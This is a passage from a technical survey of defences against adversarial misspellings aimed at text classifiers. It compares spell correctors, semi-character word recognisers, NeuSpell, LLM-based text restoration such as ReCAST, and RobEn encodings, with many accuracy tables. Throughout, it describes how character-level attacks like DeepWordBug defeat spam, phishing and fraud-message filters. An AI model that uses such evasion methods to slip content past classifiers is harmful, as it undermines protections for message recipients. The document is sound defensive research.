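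An insertion keeps all the original letters, whereas a deletion loses information and leaves a shorter string, which has more words close to it. A corrector that chooses the most frequent candidate will restore "tezam" to "team" but will change "tem" to "them". It will also change "taem" to "them", though the noisy-channel rule can avoid that mistake because swapping two letters is a more natural slip than typing "a" for "h". With "tem", missing an "a" and missing an "h" are equally ordinary slips, so the corrector needs context to choose between "team" and "them".

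Deletions are also more likely to produce another real word. Dropping the last letter of "team" gives "tea", which the corrector leaves unchanged. Both problems are less common with long words. For example, the only common word close to "compter" is "computer".

A second deletion also makes correction harder, because it can stop the corrector from considering the original word. Deleting the "c" and "o" from "record" gives "rerd", which is two edits from "record" but only one from "read", "reed", "herd" and "nerd". Norvig's rule considers words two edits away only if it finds none one edit away, so it returns "read" and never checks "record". Replacing the same two letters might give "rexqrd", which has no real word one edit away. The corrector then finds "record", "regard" and "reward" at two edits, and will usually choose "record" because it is the most common. If autocorrect ranks its candidates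 in a similar way, this would explain the 21-point gap between two replacements and two deletions.

Many people would struggle with "rerd" too, at least out of context. Gao and colleagues rely on their own judgement that most readers can understand the altered texts, and this judgement is least convincing for the two-deletion attack. An attack succeeds only if people can still read the text, so the 33.67% may exaggerate the danger.

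### Later tests of ready-made correctors

Liu and colleagues used After the Deadline, a context-aware corrector, to correct text before a similar recurrent network classified it. The deliberate attack ranked words by their gradients and gave each chosen word one random edit of the four usual kinds, up to a total edit distance of 30. For comparison, they also made texts with real human misspellings, taken from lists covering 7,392 words. Each cell shows the classifier's accuracy in percent without the corrector, then with it.

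| Texts | Unaltered | Deliberate edits | People's misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 81.2 / 80.5 | 50.4 / 67.6 | 56.9 / 64.9 |
| AG's News, 4 labels | 92.2 / 92.1 | 53.4 / 82.7 | 82.5 / 84.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 labels | 98.8 / 98.9 | 51.7 / 95.7 | 75.0 / 90.1 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 labels | 95.8 / 96.2 | 82.6 / 92.6 | 79.9 / 85.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 5 labels | 64.5 / 65.6 | 46.6 / 58.1 | 42.0 / 48.5 |

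The first column gives accuracy on unaltered texts, which was missing from the earlier test. Correction changed it by little more than a point, and raised it on three of the five datasets. Any mistakes the corrector made with names and rare words rarely changed a label.

Without a corrector, the deliberate edits lowered accuracy by an average of 34% of its original level, compared with 23% for people's misspellings. With the corrector, the misspellings did more damage, lowering accuracy by 15% compared with 9% for the deliberate edits. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack changed each word only once, while many genuine misspellings are more than two edits from the intended word. This can happen when people spell by sound. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "fisikle" for "physical", and note that the spell checker Aspell compares pronunciations as well as letters for this reason.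 However, the experiment exaggerates how badly people spell, because it misspelled every word that was on the lists.

After the Deadline recovered about 76% of the lost accuracy on AG's News. Its use of context may not explain this good result, because the attack was also much weaker there, leaving the undefended model at 53% accuracy instead of 12–15%. Autocorrect recovered 81% on average across the four single-edit attacks it was tested against, but these figures don't show that either corrector is better.

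Both tests are dated, because their classifiers were recurrent networks that learned word vectors from scratch and neither test used a large language model as the corrector. Ready-made correctors are still in use. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, compared four Python packages for cleaning email before it reaches a phishing detector. They rejected TextBlob for its limited vocabulary and pyspellchecker for relying too much on word frequency and making unnecessary changes. They chose autocorrect, the package from the 2018 test, with a limit of two edits.

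Phishing emails also contain words run together, so besides correcting spelling, the cleaning step uses a second package, Wordninja, to split strings into likely words. In one example, a fake payment notice mentions a "settlment department" and "apayment request", which become "settlement department" and "a payment request". Spelling correction alone would miss a string such as "travelagency", which isn't within two edits of any single dictionary word.

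On emails from a later period than the training data, the detector reached an accuracy of 94.26%. Labelling every email legitimate would have scored 83%. The F1 score, which combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of flagged emails that were phishing, was 84.39%. Nobody had altered these emails to fool the detector. Kulal and colleagues also tried four attacks from the TextAttack library and describe their models as resilient. But all the legitimate emails came from one energy company, Enron, between 1997 and 2002, and the phishing emails were from 2005 or later. A detector could do well on that data by learning Enron's vocabulary, whether or not it used a spell checker.

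Spell correction has shown the same limits outside text classification. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns altered instructions to robots, found that spell correction removed many near-word misspellings but could miss those that mixed letters with digits. Correction could also change a rare but valid object name into a more common word.

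### The cost of speed

Gao and colleagues had two objections to autocorrectors as a defence. The first was that the package couldn't process texts in batches, so a large number of inputs took a long time.

Words that need two edits take most of the computation. A nine-letter word has 502 single edits, and editing each result again gives around 250,000 strings to look up. Norvig gives the speed of his short program as "at least 10 words per second". At that minimum speed, the 7,600 test items in AG's News, which average 41 words each, would take more than eight hours. The actual time would be much shorter because correctly spelled words need only one lookup.

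Better algorithms avoid most of this work. Symspellpy deletes letters from the dictionary words in advance and stores the results, then deletes letters from the misspelling and looks for a match. For example, "bat" and "bad" both become "ba", so the program can find a replacement without trying all 25 other letters. Kulal and colleagues rejected Symspellpy because it uses only deletions, but deleting letters from both the dictionary words and the misspelling lets it find insertions and replacements too.

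Researchers have run autocorrect on a collection of about 176,000 emails. This doesn't show that autocorrect is fast enough for a busy mail server, but speed now looks more like an engineering problem than a reason to avoid correction.

### Misspellings as evidence

The more serious objection is that a misspelling can itself be a sign that something is wrong, and a corrector removes it before the classifier sees the text. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide malicious content in misspelled words and let the corrector turn the message into one that looks normal.

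Their finding that about 70% of unknown-word tokens in the Enron data occurred in spam gives some idea of how much evidence a corrector might remove. If spam and honest mail contained equal amounts of text, each such token would multiply the odds of spam by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. But this overstates the value of misspellings, since the token also covers correct words that are missing from the model's vocabulary. In one honest email from the data, the unknown words were "objection", "mapping" and "opposed", which a corrector with a full dictionary would not have changed.

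Correction also restores evidence that an attack has hidden. One spam message in the data contained the question "would you ref inance if you knew you'd save thousands". DeepWordBug misspelled "news" and "thousands", and the model's spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14. Correcting those two words would restore the evidence the model had used to recognise the message, which is probably worth more than the evidence from the misspellings. The objection to correction is strongest when the corrected message would look innocent and the odd spelling is the only clue.

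One way to keep both kinds of evidence is to give the classifier the original text and a count of the misspellings as well as the corrected text. Gao and colleagues didn't test this. Counting the misspellings takes little extra computation, since the corrector already identifies the words it changes, and the classifier can learn from training data how much weight to give the count. Passing on the original text is riskier, because the misspellings that caused errors before could cause them again. It is safer to send only the corrected text and the count, preferably as a share of all words so that long messages aren't penalised for their length.

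The count could be useful for detecting spam, but it is weak evidence of whether a film reviewer liked the film. If the classifier learned mostly from well-spelled messages, using the count could also disadvantage honest writers who make many mistakes, such as the job applicants in the WhatsApp system that Kumar and colleagues were building. An attacker can keep the count low by changing only one or two important words.

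Misspellings are also becoming weaker evidence of phishing. Kulal and colleagues point out that bad spelling and grammar used to give many phishing emails away, but criminals can now use language models to write them without mistakes. A classifier that learned from older mail to treat a low misspelling count as a sign of legitimate email would be more likely to let those messages through.

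## Word recognition models trained on misspelled text

A word recognition model is a neural network that takes a sentence with possible misspellings and outputs the intended word at each position. Developers train it on sentences they have misspelled on purpose, and can fit it to the texts the classifier handles and the edits the attacker prefers. A ready-made corrector such as autocorrect works the same way for all texts and edits. Pruthi and colleagues put a word recognition model in front of their classifiers and found that it protected the classifiers better than a spell checker did.

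### An input that ignores letter order

Their model builds on a design that Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, based on research into how people read jumbled words. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sakaguchi and colleagues cite, readers' eyes stopped 10.4 times on a normal sentence, 11.4 times when the inner letters of some words were out of order, and 13.0 times when the jumbling affected the beginnings of the words. The order of the inner letters seems to matter least.

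The semi-character network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring the order of those middle letters.

| Word | First | Inner letters, in alphabetical order | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beutiful (drop) | b | e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beaurtiful (add) | b | a, e, f, i, r, t, u, u | l |
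| beaytiful (keyboard) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, y | l |

"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have identical rows, so the network gives the same output for both. This holds for every swap of inner letters, and even for a complete scramble such as "bufituael". The other edits change one or two of the counts, so the network has to learn to map "beutiful" to "beautiful".

Each of the three parts becomes a list of numbers, with one number for each possible character. Pruthi and colleagues used 66 characters, so each word became a list of 198 numbers. These lists go into an LSTM. Theirs is bidirectional, so the words on both sides of a misspelling can influence the correction. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and outputs the most probable one.

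Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the original network on news text in which nearly every word of four or more letters had an error. It restored 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% of those with an added letter and 85.7% of those with a missing letter. Enchant, an ordinary spell checker, restored 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0% respectively. Missing letters were the hardest for both, as they were for autocorrect.

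Pruthi and colleagues object that the test covered only words in the network's vocabulary. A network that could output just a few words could score 100% on such a test because all other words would be excluded, but an attacker would misspell those excluded words.

Discarding letter order also makes some correctly spelled words indistinguishable, such as "form" and "from", or "sacred" and "scared", which could matter to a sentiment model. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found 1,372 such words in the British National Corpus, about 0.12% of its vocabulary. But some of them are very common. On average each occurred 1,828 times, for a total of about 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words.

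Context usually makes clear which word the writer meant. When Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous words and had BERT choose between the possible originals, it chose correctly 96.58% of the time. At that rate, only about one word in 1,200 would be wrong. A small LSTM would probably do somewhat worse than BERT, but that loss is minor compared with the benefit of preventing attackers from using swaps.

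### Training on corrupted reviews

Pruthi and colleagues trained their network on 8,544 film reviews. They gave each word a random edit of one of the four usual kinds and trained the network to output the original review. If w₁ to wₙ are the original words and w′₁ to w′ₙ the misspelled ones, training minimises

loss = − Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w′₁, …, w′ₙ)

The loss is low when the network gives every original word a high probability. The noisy-channel rule needs separate estimates of how common each word is and how likely each misspelling is, whereas this network learns both together, along with the effect of context. Training requires no sentiment labels, so developers can train on any text they have and use one recogniser with several classifiers.

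The main weakness is the limited vocabulary. The reviews contain more than 16,000 different words, but the network can output only 10,000 and labels everything else unknown. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for these cases. Suppose "downbeat" is outside the 10,000 words and an attacker has changed it to "dwnbeat":

- The pass-through fallback sends "dwnbeat" to the classifier unchanged.
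- The neutral fallback sends the word "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback consults a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, which may restore "downbeat".

They first measured the word error rate, the share of words that come out wrong, after making a random edit to every word of four or more letters except function words. After the Deadline, the context-aware spell checker that Liu and colleagues also tested, had an error rate of 11.2%. The semi-character network's error rate was 10.2% with the pass-through fallback, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the background model.

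Much of that difference comes from the 5.25% of test words that never occurred in the training reviews, which only the background model could restore. Using the background model for every word gave a higher error rate, 8.7%, because its training reviews had different word frequencies. It works better to use the specialised model for common words and the larger background model for the rest.

### The sentiment test

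A defence should be judged by whether the classifier still gives the right label. Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker try every permitted edit on the recogniser and classifier together and keep whichever did the most damage. This attack was adaptive, so it was a harder test than DeepWordBug was for autocorrect. The table gives the BERT sentiment model's accuracy in percent.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
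|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The second and third rows show attempts to make BERT itself more robust instead of correcting its input. Training on random edits adds a randomly misspelled copy of each review to the training data. Adversarial training adds misspelled reviews that fool the current model, retrains it, and repeats until its accuracy under attack stops improving. Neither helped much, and both left BERT less accurate after two edits than it had been without a defence. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models handled the misspellings in their training data but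 not attacks on new words. These models also learn about spelling only indirectly, from sentiment labels, while a word recogniser is trained on the correct word for each misspelling.

The neutral fallback recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that BERT had lost, whether the attack made one edit or two. After a single edit, one review in four still got the wrong label. The attack was also limited, because it could alter only the inside of longer words, and for two edits it kept the most damaging first edit instead of trying every pair. Later attacks broke this defence.

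The results by kind of edit show where the protection comes from. These figures are for one edit.

| Edit | No defence (%) | After the Deadline (%) | Neutral fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1 | 84.5 | 88.3 |
| Drop | 59.2 | 73.0 | 81.1 |
| Keyboard replacement | 54.3 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| Add | 46.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

With the neutral fallback, swaps leave accuracy unchanged, as the encoding guarantees. With pass-through, swaps lowered accuracy to 85.5%, because BERT receives the misspelling itself when the network labels a swapped word unknown. The recogniser's advantage over the spell checker is largest for dropped letters, but the spell checker did slightly better on keyboard replacements.

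### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

The background model restored more words than the neutral fallback, yet BERT was less accurate under attack with it. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of distinct inputs to the classifier that an attacker can produce through the recogniser, divided by the number of edits tried:

S = average over sentences s of [ u(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) ÷ n ]

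Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the n edited versions of a sentence s, and W is the recogniser. V converts the recogniser's output into the form the classifier uses, such as word pieces, and u is the number of different results. For instance, "beautiful" has six possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters. The recogniser gives the same output for all six, so its sensitivity to swaps in that word is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%.

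Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity by picking a random word in each sentence and trying every permitted edit on it. The figures here are for classifiers that, like BERT, can distinguish between unknown strings.

| Fallback | Word error rate (%) | Sensitivity (%) | BERT's accuracy after one edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 |
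| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 |

With the neutral fallback, every misspelling that the network fails to recognise becomes "a". An attacker can use this to delete a word, but gains nothing by trying other misspellings of that word that the network also fails to recognise. The background model instead predicts one of about 78,000 words, and may turn different misspellings of "downbeat" into different words. Most of its predictions may be right, which lowers the word error rate, but the attacker needs only one wrong prediction that changes the label. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the worst edit available rather than the typical random edit that word error rate describes.

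The whole-word classifier can be used to test this explanation, because it turns every unknown string into the same token, so passing a misspelling through gives the attacker no extra options. Sensitivity is 11.3% for both pass-through and the neutral word, and 13.1% for the background model. Accuracy after one edit is 63.2% for the first two and 59.6% for the background model.

Sensitivity doesn't explain all of the results. For the classifier that combines words and characters, pass-through did as well as the neutral word after one edit, although its sensitivity was nearly three times as high. For BERT, the neutral word led the background model by two points after one edit but by only half a point after two edits. There is good evidence that a recogniser should limit the attacker's options, but weaker evidence that the neutral word is a better fallback than the background model.

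Sensitivity can also be misleading for comparing kinds of edit. With the neutral fallback, it was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for added letters, even though swaps did no harm and added letters did the most. The formula divides by the number of edits tried, and a word allows far more insertions than swaps. But an attacker benefits from the number of different outputs, however many edits it takes to find them.

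### The price on clean text

The recogniser processes every text, including unattacked ones. With the neutral fallback, clean accuracy on the sentiment test fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all mistakes matter equally and each attacked review contains the most damaging single edit, the neutral fallback gives better overall accuracy than no defence once more than about 6% of reviews are attacked. The threshold is about 3.5% for the background model and about 2% for pass-through. The neutral fallback is more accurate overall than the background model only if at least a third of all reviews are attacked.

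The loss of accuracy was greater in paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the recogniser for this task and tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs.

| Defence | No attack (%) | One edit (%) | Two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

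The neutral fallback lost five points on clean text because it replaced some correctly spelled names with "a". This does little harm in a film review, where an actor's name is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion. But two sentences that differ only in a name can mean different things, and replacing both names hides the difference. Pass-through kept the names and lost nothing on clean text. After two edits, it scored one point lower than the neutral fallback, or two of the 200 pairs, so it is the better choice for this task.

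### NeuSpell

If recognition errors were the main problem, a recogniser that used context better should have given much stronger protection. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) tested this with *NeuSpell*, a toolkit of ten spelling correctors. They wanted to fix errors whose correction depends on context, such as "thaught", which should become "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" but "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship".

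One of their improvements was to the training data. They collected 109,000 pairs of real misspellings and corrections, and used 20 million more pairs from a search engine's logs to learn which letters people confuse. On a test set with nearly 70,000 misspellings, mostly by people learning English, a semi-character network corrected 64.2% of them when trained on random edits and 76.0% when trained on realistic errors. A recogniser does best on the kinds of error it was trained on, which is a problem for a defence because the attacker chooses the errors.

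They also gave the semi-character network word vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. This version corrected 79.8% of the learners' misspellings, compared with 76.7% for the plain network and 48.7% for the spell checker Aspell. It took 15.8 milliseconds per sentence on a graphics processor, while the plain network took 2.8.

For the attack test, Jayanthi and colleagues retrained the ELMo version on film reviews with random edits and repeated the sentiment experiment with the three BiLSTM classifiers, but not BERT. They report that it beat the earlier recogniser in most cases. They compared it only with the pass-through fallback, so the last column adds the neutral fallback from the original experiment. Each cell gives accuracy in percent after one edit and after two.

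| Classifier's input | Pass-through | NeuSpell with ELMo | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 63.2 / 52.4 | 64.0 / 58.0 | 63.2 / 54.0 |
| Characters | 51.6 / 39.8 | 51.5 / 41.0 | 55.2 / 48.4 |
| Words and characters | 61.5 / 56.5 | 64.0 / 54.5 | 61.5 / 55.5 |

NeuSpell did best with word-level classifiers, which treat all unknown strings alike. Its correctors leave a word unchanged when they can't identify it, so a character-level classifier still receives whatever the attacker typed. Replacing these words with the neutral word "a" helped the character-level classifier more than adding ELMo did. With that classifier, NeuSpell was seven points behind the neutral-word replacement after two edits.

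### Large language models as correctors

Newer classifiers still need protection from misspellings. In tests for *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human judgements about long answers, DeepWordBug changed the output of a classifier built on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, for 25% of the test items. TextFooler, which uses synonyms, changed 15.6%. Random typos do less damage. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that typos and other noise lowered the accuracy of Jev, a system that identifies what a user wants, by between 0.7 and 2.2 points on average. But a few well-placed typos reversed decisions that a fine-tuned model had made with high confidence.

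A large language model seems ideal for recognising misspelled words because it has a huge vocabulary, uses the whole text as context and was trained on text containing many misspellings. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 could accurately rebuild words even after extreme scrambling.

The most relevant test uses Chinese text messages in which senders disguise words about fraud, gambling or pornography. For example, they replace the first character of "WeChat" with one that sounds the same, put symbols between characters, or split a character into its parts. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, both to restore the original wording and to classify the message. It was tested on 1,000 real messages, about a quarter of them harmless.

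| Method | Accuracy (%) | Risky messages caught (%) | Harmless messages flagged (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify directly | 75.8 | 79.2 | 6.8 | 0.67 |
| Classify directly, with more disguised training messages | 80.6 | 85.1 | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| Restore the text, then classify | 83.4 | 86.2 | 2.8 | 1.42 |
| ReCAST | 86.6 | 89.5 | 2.8 | 0.71 |

Restoring the text before classifying it raised accuracy by almost eight points and cut false alarms from 17 to seven, though the test included only 250 harmless messages. It also doubled the average processing time. On one high-end processor, restoration reduced the system's speed from about 335 messages a second to about 150. This could double hardware spending for a phone company that has to screen every message.

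ReCAST avoids most of that overhead by restoring text only during training. In the first stage, the model learns to mark the disguised passages, name the trick used in each, write out the restored message and label it. In the second, it is trained mostly to output the label alone, but 10% of the examples keep the full format so that it doesn't lose the ability to restore text. In use, it receives the unrestored message and outputs only a label. This was more accurate than restoring the text and then classifying it, perhaps because the restorer's mistakes carry over to a separate classifier.

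These results are encouraging because the messages came from real traffic, but nobody searched for new disguises that would defeat ReCAST. Its flags would also be less reliable if risky messages were rarer than in the test set. If only 1% of messages were risky, about a quarter of its flags would be right at the same detection and false alarm rates.

Language models also make unrequested changes. A spell checker replaces one word at a time, whereas a language model can rewrite the sentence. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025), the model Aya changed "I haven't got my mobile phone with me" to "I hadn't brought my mobile phone with me". The original was correct, and the rewrite changes the tense and adds a reason for the phone's absence. That study asked for grammatical correction, which invites more rewriting than a request to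 fix only spelling. But *Learning from Mistakes* (2024), on repairing attacked Chinese text, also treats over-correction as an inherent problem of language models.

Huang and colleagues tried to keep the model from inventing content by instructing it to restore only passages it is confident about and not to add any amount, phone number or organisation that the message doesn't contain. These rules matter when the restored text goes to a classifier, because an invented payment request could make an honest message look like fraud.

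A language model can also make a text worse when correcting it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) tested models on correcting the output of handwriting recognition software. The same model improved the text on some datasets and damaged it on others, and all the open-source models increased the error rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and recognition errors differ from deliberate misspellings, but the results are a reason to measure accuracy on clean text before installing such a corrector.

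Some published gains depend on information that a real filter wouldn't have. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite news items that TextFooler had altered, and BERT's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 81.3%. However, the prompt included the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to it. When the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy reached 52.7%. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, so these results don't show how well GPT-3.5 would have repaired misspellings.

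The case for a separate corrector is weaker when the classifier is a large language model. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models coped with more typos than smaller ones, although they still lost accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a detector and a repair step on four open-weight models, using maths problems and yes-or-no questions that contained swapped letters. The repair did not significantly restore accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and in one it made accuracy significantly worse. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

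*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result for typos in the letters that make up Korean syllables. Running a correction model first or warning the language model that the question might contain typos gave little or no reliable improvement. Having the model reason step by step before answering worked better and also raised accuracy on clean questions. Because this reasoning takes extra computation, the researchers used signs of typos in the model's internal activity to decide which questions needed it, which kept most of the gain with less computation.

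## Giving a word and its misspellings the same code

A corrector has to guess the intended word, and an attacker needs only one wrong guess that changes the label. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposed RobEn, a defence that avoids guessing by giving a word and its likely misspellings the same code and showing the classifier only the codes. If "beautiful", "beuatiful" and "beutiful" share a code, the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. RobEn takes the idea behind sensitivity, limiting the number of different inputs an attacker can produce, to its limit.

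A RobEn classifier f has two parts:

f(x) = g(α(x))

Here x is the text, α is a fixed function that turns each word into a code, and g is a model trained in the ordinary way on coded texts. Any model can serve as g, including BERT. Since α doesn't depend on the task, developers can build it once and use it with many classifiers.

Jones and colleagues built the function α by sorting 100,000 common English words into groups and giving all the words in a group the same code. A string outside this vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could be a misspelling of, or a single code for unknowns if there is no such word. To make use of BERT's pretraining on English, they used the most frequent word in each group as its code. The function encodes each word separately, without using context.

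### Words whose misspellings overlap

One misspelling can come from several words. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "bad", "bold", "bored" and "bland", and the attacker can make one edit to the inside of each word.

| Misspelling | Words it could come from |
|---|---|
| boad | bad (adding "o"), bold (replacing "l") |
| blad | bad (adding "l"), bland (dropping "n") |
| bord | bold (replacing "l"), bored (dropping "e") |

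"Boad" is a possible misspelling of both "bad" and "bold", but it can have only one code. If "bad" and "bold" have different codes, an attacker can change the code of at least one of them by replacing it with "boad". Complete protection therefore requires giving both words the same code. "Bad" also shares a misspelling with "bland", and "bold" shares one with "bored", so all four words end up in one group, although "bored" and "bland" have no misspelling in common. Jones and colleagues call this way of grouping words the connected component method.

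The code for this group is "bad", its most frequent word, so the classifier receives "a bold film" as "a bad film". It learns from its training reviews that "bad" usually means criticism, so it may mislabel the praise even when nobody has attacked the text.

Their second method, agglomerative clustering, accepts some risk from misspellings to keep more words apart. It starts with each word in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves a score, and stops when no merger would improve it. The score is

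Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Developers choose γ, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between the two goals:

stability = − Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

fidelity = − Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Both sums run over the vocabulary, and ρ(w) is the share of all word occurrences that are w. |B(w)| is the number of codes an attacker can give w with the allowed edits, so stability is highest when every word has only one possible code. In the second formula, v(w) is a list of numbers with a 1 in the position for w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the average of these lists over the words in w's group, weighted by frequency. A word with its own code doesn't reduce fidelity. Merging two common words reduces it a lot, but adding a rare word to a common word's group has little effect.

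Suppose "bad" accounts for 70% of the occurrences of the four words, "bold" for 15%, "bored" for 10% and "bland" for 5%, and γ is 0.4.

| Groups | Average codes per word | Loss of fidelity | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate words | 1.30 | 0 | −0.780 |
| "Bold" with "bored", the others separate | 1.20 | 0.120 | −0.768 |
| All four together | 1.00 | 0.475 | −0.790 |

The algorithm merges "bold" with "bored" and then stops. "Bad" now has its own code, but "bold", which is praise, and "bored", which is a complaint, share one because the score depends on spelling and frequency, not meaning.

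### Checking every allowed typo

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one of the four usual edits to every word in the text, with any letter as a replacement, as long as the word's first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under these rules, and a film review in their tests has about 10⁹⁷ on average.

No one could run a classifier on that many texts, but g receives only the codes. If three words in a review have two possible codes each and the rest have one, the review has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coded versions. Running g on all eight shows whether any allowed combination of typos changes the label. With the agglomerative codes, 66% of the film reviews had just one coded version. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 coded versions as successes for the attacker.

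This makes it possible to calculate exact robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on it, because a better attack might find a harmful typo that the first one missed. When Jones and colleagues attacked RobEn with a search that tried a small sample of the possible typos, its average accuracy was 73.4%. Its exact robust accuracy, found by checking every coded version, was 71.3%.

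### Comparison with a typo corrector

Jones and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One task is to label film reviews, two are to judge whether a pair of sentences or questions means the same thing, two are to judge whether one text follows from another, and one is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They compared RobEn with the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, which was retrained for each task and used the neutral word "a" as its fallback. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on unattacked texts, then on attacked ones.

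| Task | No defence | Typo corrector | RobEn, agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8 / 8.7 | 89.6 / 53.2 | 83.1 / 80.7 |
| Same meaning, news (MRPC) | 87.7 / 10.0 | 80.9 / 30.1 | 83.8 / 80.9 |
| Same meaning, questions (QQP) | 91.3 / 17.4 | 87.6 / 52.0 | 85.0 / 81.4 |
| Does it follow? (MNLI) | 84.6 / 0.7 | 75.9 / 23.0 | 69.1 / 62.8 |
| Does it follow? (RTE) | 71.1 / 1.8 | 54.9 / 21.3 | 59.2 / 49.8 |
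| Does it answer? (QNLI) | 88.6 / 0.7 | 80.5 / 32.3 | 76.6 / 71.9 |
| Average | 86.2 / 6.6 | 78.2 / 35.3 | 76.1 / 71.3 |

RobEn's figures for attacked texts are exact. The other figures come from the limited search, and a better attack could lower them, so RobEn's average lead over the corrector is at least 36 points.

RobEn also beats Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser on the easier test they used. Their recogniser kept BERT's accuracy at 75.0% on film reviews after a single edit, while RobEn guarantees 80.7% on the test reviews even when the attacker edits every word. Limiting how many words the attacker can change doesn't help RobEn much, since its average accuracy is already at its lowest when the attacker can change four.

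The simpler connected component method did nearly as well as agglomerative clustering. Its average robust accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 71.3%, and its clean accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 76.1%.

### What the shared codes cost

RobEn reduced BERT's clean accuracy by ten points on average. The largest loss, 15.5 points, was on one of the tasks where the model judges whether one text follows from another, and where changing a single word can reverse the answer. The loss was under four points when the model judged whether two news sentences had the same meaning.

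On film reviews, RobEn has higher overall accuracy than an undefended BERT once about 13% of the reviews are attacked this way, and higher than the corrector once about 19% are. Against attackers who make only one edit, RobEn may not beat the corrector until nearly half of the reviews are attacked. It therefore suits a classifier under constant attack better than one that receives mostly unaltered text.

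How much accuracy is lost also depends on which misspellings the developers list. Jones and colleagues built a second set of codes for an attacker who can only rearrange the inner letters of words. Like the semi-character network, these codes ignore the order of the inner letters, which means far fewer words have to share a code. Average accuracy was 81.4% with or without an attack. On film reviews it was 93.2%, less than a percentage point below BERT's accuracy on clean text.

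The guarantee applies only to the listed misspellings. It doesn't cover a second edit to the same word, a changed first letter or a digit in place of a letter. Developers could add these to the list, but more words would then have misspellings in common. Either more words would have to share codes, or the attacker would have more codes to choose from.

### Certificates for edits anywhere in a text

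Other defences set a limit on the number of edits and allow any edit within it. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe LipsLev, which limits how much each character edit can change the classifier's scores. Suppose the score for "positive" is 2.7 higher than the score for "negative", and no single edit can change that lead by more than 1. Two edits can then reduce the lead to 0.7 at worst, so the label is safe. In general,

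number of edits certified = ⌊lead ÷ G⌋

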